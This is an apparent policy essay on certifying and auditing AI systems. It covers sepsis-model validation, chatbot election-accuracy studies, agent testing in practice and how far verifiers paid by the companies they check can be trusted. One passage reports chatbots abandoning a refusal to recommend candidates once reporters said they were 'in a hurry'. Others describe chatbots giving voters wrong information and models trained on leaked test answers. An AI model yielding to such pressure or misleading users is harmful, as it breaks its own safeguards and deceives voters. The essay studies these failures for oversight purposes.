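Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

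Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in just 183 of the stays with an alert, so the model could have given them information they needed in about one in 38 of those stays.

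Epic had calculated correctly, but Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and his team had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

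Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. But for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, outside studies averaged 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, which suggests that a developer's test can be a decent guide. The readmission test probably held up better because records show plainly whether a patient returned to hospital, whereas identifying sepsis takes judgement.

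Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

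The new version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it on its own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version, still running in the background, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

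Even so, a certificate that gave only the AUC would have left out most of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. On Epic's advice, the study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of Michigan's cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

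### How a sound test can mislead

The people in a test sample may differ from those who later use the system. Epic's first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Suppose a shop's refund agent gets 1% of routine requests wrong and 20% of disputed ones. If disputes make up 5% of the test, the agent's error rate in the test is just under 2%. If disputes rise to 25% of requests after Christmas, the error rate becomes 5.75%, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop could have predicted this if the agent's certificate had listed the two rates separately.

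Flawed labels in the test data do more damage than a small sample, because testing more cases doesn't correct them. Testing on ten times as many patients would only have given Epic a more precise measurement of how well its model predicted billing codes.

Developers may train a model on leaked test questions without knowing it. If an agent can really do 80% of the work but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 86% (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80).

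Systems also change after the test, for example when a developer replaces the model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that performance can decline even when the software stays the same, because the world around it changes.

Finally, people adapt to the system. Once customers discover that writing "arrived damaged" brings an instant refund, more of them will write it. In hospitals, this effect can make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both would count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model came into use, so this probably didn't distort the results much. A hospital can avoid the problem by recording scores without showing them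 to staff, but then it learns nothing about how staff respond to alerts.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters ask. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

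Language mattered too. The chatbots failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test, found that 12% of answers were potentially misleading, about twice as high a share. But ISD counted every inaccurate or outdated answer as potentially misleading, so its figure is more comparable to the nonprofit's 13.9%.

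Anthropic had published much better results in April. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of 600 election requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Opus searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterms, and Sonnet for 95%. These tests measured whether Claude followed Anthropic's election policy and looked for current information, but not whether its answers were right. The results therefore don't contradict the October findings, though a voter could easily have mistaken them for evidence of accuracy. Anthropic had also released newer models by October.

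Anthropic objected that part of the October research used its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR. Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable, because its own website shows voters a banner linking to a reliable source, which people who use Claude through another company's app may never see. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline, and those people need accurate answers too. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that companies made the same objection to an earlier test. A certificate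 would have to name the product tested, because one for "Claude" would be too vague to settle such a dispute.

NPR also ran its own small test on five chatbots. All of them refused at first to recommend candidates, so a test that stopped there would have shown full compliance. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry" and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini produced lists for some of NPR's three imaginary voters.

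### How companies test the agents they use

Companies that run agents seem to put little trust in tests before release. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark. Instead, they compared versions on real users, collected feedback and observed the results. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output.

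The teams also limited the harm an agent's mistakes could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Just over half served the company's own employees, who can spot errors more easily and suffer less from them. One team let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system.

Some of this caution comes from a shortage of good tests, not from evidence that tests fail. Teams in regulated industries spent months collecting and labelling data, and AI agents used in insurance got feedback only after a mistake had cost money or delayed a patient's approval. But the interviews also show that tests can go out of date. Switching to a new model could break a working agent because its instructions and tests suited the old model's behaviour, so one team kept old models running alongside new ones.

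Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks and studied mainly agents that had reached users, so the survey probably overrepresents careful teams. It is also a year old, and companies may now let better models take more steps.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government agency IMDA, started a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to examine the finished application, not just the model inside it. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, Changi Airport's chatbot and a bank's email generator.

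Ready-made benchmarks were of little use except for general risks such as offensive content. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that testers used them for five applications, wrote application-specific test data for nine, and simulated unusual situations for ten. For example, the testing firm Resaro introduced missing values and wrong numbers into 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant. Most organisations had few past records to build tests from. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants found it easy to run tests but had more trouble deciding what to test and what the results meant.

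Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some with limited groups of users. The organisers could have compared each test result with the application's record in use, which is the evidence this debate lacks. But they chose not to ask for the test results, perhaps because companies would have been less willing to take part. The pilot shows that outside testing of finished products is practical, but not that the results predict behaviour in use. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) page says the pilot continues as a permanent programme, so the organisers could still make the comparison.

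IMDA used the pilot to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The Starter Kit rejects a universal pass mark. It deals mostly with tests before release but says that monitoring afterwards "remains essential".

### Keeping a certificate up to date

Under continuous assurance, a certificate is valid only while the product and its use stay within stated conditions, and somebody keeps checking that they do. A certificate for the refund agent might lapse when:

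- the developer replaces the model, or the integrator changes its instructions, tools or permissions;
- the shop changes its refund policy;
- a kind of request that was rare in the test becomes common;
- the error rate in a random sample of real refunds rises above the certified limit;
- a year has passed.

A full retest after every change would be too expensive, so the verifier and the vendor can agree in advance which changes need one, much as is done for medical devices under the FDA's change plans. For smaller changes, the vendor can run the same few hundred requests through the old and new versions and examine every case where the results differ. Retesting on a fixed timetable is less reliable, because even AIUC-1's quarterly retests could miss a short-lived version such as Fable 5.1.

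Developers sometimes change a model without telling customers. A shop can watch for this by sending its agent the same test requests every night. The shop first has to measure how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed, or it will raise false alarms.

Staged release gives a new version a small share of the work before it gets the rest. Suppose a shop makes 2,000 refunds a week and lets the new version handle 5% of them, with a person checking each one. After three weeks it has 300 checked refunds. If the shop withdraws the new version at seven errors, it has about a 3% chance of wrongly withdrawing a version with a 1% error rate, and about a 96% chance of correctly withdrawing one with a 4% error rate. The worse version would make about 12 errors during the trial, all on checked refunds, compared with about 240 if it handled every refund for those three weeks.

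After full release, software can automatically flag a refund larger than the order or a sudden rise in failed tool calls. It is much worse at spotting a plausible but wrong answer. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a second model rate each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and had people check a random sample of the answers that the second model rated with high confidence. Without the random sample, nobody would find the mistakes that both models miss.

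Monitoring finds failures only after they happen, so it can't replace testing when the first one could kill someone.

### Who would have to share data

The developer would have to tell integrators and deployers before it changed or withdrew a model, and give each version a name they could check. Integrators would report changes to instructions, tools and permissions. The deployer has the most valuable data: real requests, their number, and what happened later, such as which refunds staff had to reverse. The verifier needs a random sample of this data and should publish its results.

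Privacy is the main obstacle to checking whether tests predict behaviour in use. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. AI Verify Foundation reports that Singapore's testers had trouble installing their software inside the deployers' networks in the time available, so many relied on remote access or anonymised records.

The sepsis researchers avoided this problem by having each health system run the same analysis on its own patients and combining only the results, so no patient records left their hospital. Shops could likewise analyse their own refund records and share only the results. Vendors would also have to be more open than Epic. The researchers got its test results for the second version through a video meeting, although 731 hospitals were using the product.

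### What a test before release can certify

A failed test is a better guide to behaviour in use than a passed one. A chatbot that gives testers the wrong registration deadline will probably give it to voters too, whereas one that answers 500 questions correctly may still fail on a question nobody thought to ask. How much a pass is worth depends on the use:

| Use | What a test can certify in advance | What somebody must check in use |
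|---|---|---|
| Copying totals from invoices | The error rate for a named version and stated types of invoice | Whether new types of invoice appear |
| Refunds within a spending limit | That the software enforces the limit, and the error rate for each kind of request | Whether customers change what they ask for |
| Predicting sepsis | Accuracy on the hospital's own recent patients, and the right alert setting | How staff respond, and whether patients do better |
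| Advice on voting or housing law | That the chatbot answers the tested questions correctly on a given date | Random answers, marked by someone who knows the current rules |
| An agent with wide access to a company's computers | That permissions, backups and the off switch work | Almost everything the agent does |

Certification can be the main safeguard for systems that handle invoices, and for those that handle refunds once the payment software limits the damage from errors. Regular sampling matters more for legal advice to the public, because the rules change and users rarely notice mistakes. Sepsis prediction needs both certification and sampling, and a hospital should start with a silent trial on its own patients. Testers can't list the situations that an agent with wide access will meet, so a company should widen the agent's permissions only as the agent's record in use improves.

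## Can verifiers be trusted when the verified company pays?

A verifier that checks a random sample of a shop's refunds probably hopes the shop will hire it again next year. Supporters of private verification think independence rules can keep the verifier honest. Many supporters of public regulation think the temptation to go easy on the shop is too strong, and want officials to do the checking or at least choose who does it.

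### What the client controls

The company being verified usually chooses the verifier, decides what it will examine, pays it, and can hire a different one next time. This control lets the company get a flattering report without bribing anyone. It can pick a verifier known for leniency, leave its worst product out of the audit, and pay for three weeks of work on a job that needs ten.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years. Overlooking a serious fault protects $500,000 in profit. If there is a 2% chance that anyone finds out, and exposure would cost the verifier $5 million in damages and lost business, the expected cost of overlooking the fault is only $100,000. A supervisor who raised the chance of discovery to 20% would raise that cost to $1 million, more than the profit protected. Alternatively, someone other than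 the client could choose the verifier each year, so that leniency no longer protected the $500,000.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

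Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They took 473 plants and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old rules. For the others they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
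- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

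Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, mainly because they had cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

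Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It can rule out that the new system simply attracted better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

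They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest. India's new national rules bar auditors from projects where they have financial or family ties. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* says that a randomised process will assign the work. But Mongabay India reports that companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. Those guidelines will determine whether India keeps one of the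 main parts of the experiment.

### New York City's hiring law

The closest evidence for AI comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain hiring software must get an independent audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the rate at which the software selects its members by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further.

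In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, as a motivated job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every published audit report and found 44.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these low numbers don't prove that hundreds of them broke it. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of two employers using the same product, one may have to publish an audit while the other is exempt because it says its managers treat the score as one factor among many. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has declared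 itself exempt, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also had a good reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies with the law but gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although people in the audit business said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fall below that level.

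Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If every employer with a good result publishes it but only one in 25 of those with a bad result does, the public sees 52 reports, and 96% of them are good.

New York's experience is therefore weaker evidence than Gujarat's that auditors lie for their clients, because nobody repeated the audits to check the ratios. It is much better evidence that clients don't need a dishonest auditor if they control who gets audited and what the public sees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

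Enforcement did little to make up for this. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, which rejected applicants are seldom in a position to make. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

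Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had taken those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The department was therefore checking the employers most likely to have complied. It fully accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. That may change under a new commissioner with a bigger budget and more staff. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* advised companies to prepare for tougher enforcement and to list the hiring software they use.

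### Breast implants, aircraft and company accounts

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. PIP paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the business records or ordered tests of the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

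TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. If so, paying the certifier from a neutral fund would not have exposed the fraud, but a surprise visit or a laboratory test of one implant might have. European law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

Some of the people who certified the Boeing 737 MAX worked for Boeing, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. The plane had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor, and this software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA had been surveyed internally in 2016, and 39% of those who responded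 said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, so a government engineer with the same information might have approved it too. A certifier inside the company is more likely to notice such a deception, but is much less useful if he fears for his job. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere.

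American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that refused to let the board's inspectors in. He found that auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that shut out inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less convincing than a randomised experiment, but it is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat's repeat readings.

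Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. The board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can also be corrupted. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained its confidential lists of audits due for inspection. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating on internal training exams.

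### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the verifier | Shopping for a lenient one | Each new verifier has to learn the company's systems |
| Pooled fees | Losing income after a harsh report | Somebody must collect a levy and set a fair price |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditing one's own work, or angling for a job with the client | Fewer experienced people are available |
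| Accreditation | Hiring someone who can't do the work | New firms find it harder to enter the market |
| Repeat checks by an auditor of auditors | False or careless reports | Part of the work is done twice, by a second set of experts |
| Published scope | Passing off a narrow audit as a broad one | The company reveals something about its systems |
| Liability for the verifier | Carelessness | Insurance is expensive, and reports fill up with caveats |

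Repeat checks needn't be extravagant. If an audit costs $450,000, fully repeating one in five would add an average of $90,000 per audit. Repeating only the most important measurements would cost much less.

Professional AI assessors disagree about where to start. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says he would begin with accreditation because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He also wants specialist insurance to make liability easier for auditors to bear. Both measures would help his industry grow, and accreditation would also help buyers. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed false reports, so accreditation probably has to be combined with repeat checks.

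Even honest, competent verifiers can check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York's hiring law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Random assignment and pooled fees would not have helped. A public authority would have had to decide which software the law covered and collect the audits itself so that employers could not withhold bad ones.

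### Few experts and no agreed pass mark

Gujarat's repeat readings worked because both teams measured the same chimney in the same way, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. AI verifiers seldom have such a limit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps the client define a good result in every project. This is sensible because the client knows what the product is for, but it also gives the client some influence over the pass mark. A second verifier who used a different definition could not show that the first had been lenient.

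Even honest verifiers will disagree by chance. Suppose an AI agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and two verifiers each check 300 refunds. Their error counts will differ by six or more about one time in nine, so a gap of that size in a single repeat check is weak evidence of dishonesty. A supervisor can learn much more from a long series of repeat checks, because honest verifiers are too harsh about as often as they are too lenient. An honest verifier would count fewer errors than the supervisor in at least 17 of 20 audits only about one time in 800.

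A firm that checks refund agents could easily do 20 audits a year, but one that audits frontier developers might have three clients and could be lenient for years before a pattern emerged.

The shortage of experts also weakens random assignment. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Fathom reports that a large company looking for an AI evaluator calls one of a handful of recognised names. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer and three of them have recently worked for it, a strict cooling-off rule leaves only one eligible firm, so the choice can't be random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's business. For a frontier developer, a public body could appoint a verifier for three years and let neither side end the contract early. The verifier would have time to learn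 the company's systems and would not have to please the company to keep the work.

The Gujarat design therefore transfers best to ordinary products with countable failures, such as wrong refunds, or to safeguards that either work or don't, such as a spending limit. It transfers much less well to judging whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe are adequate. Honest experts may disagree about that, and a regulator would need its own experts to check the verifier.

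Someone also has to act on truthful reports. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had good reason to expect punishment, because in the year before the experiment the pollution board had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. Under the White House accord, only the company's own board has to consider the findings, so even an honest auditor could change very little.
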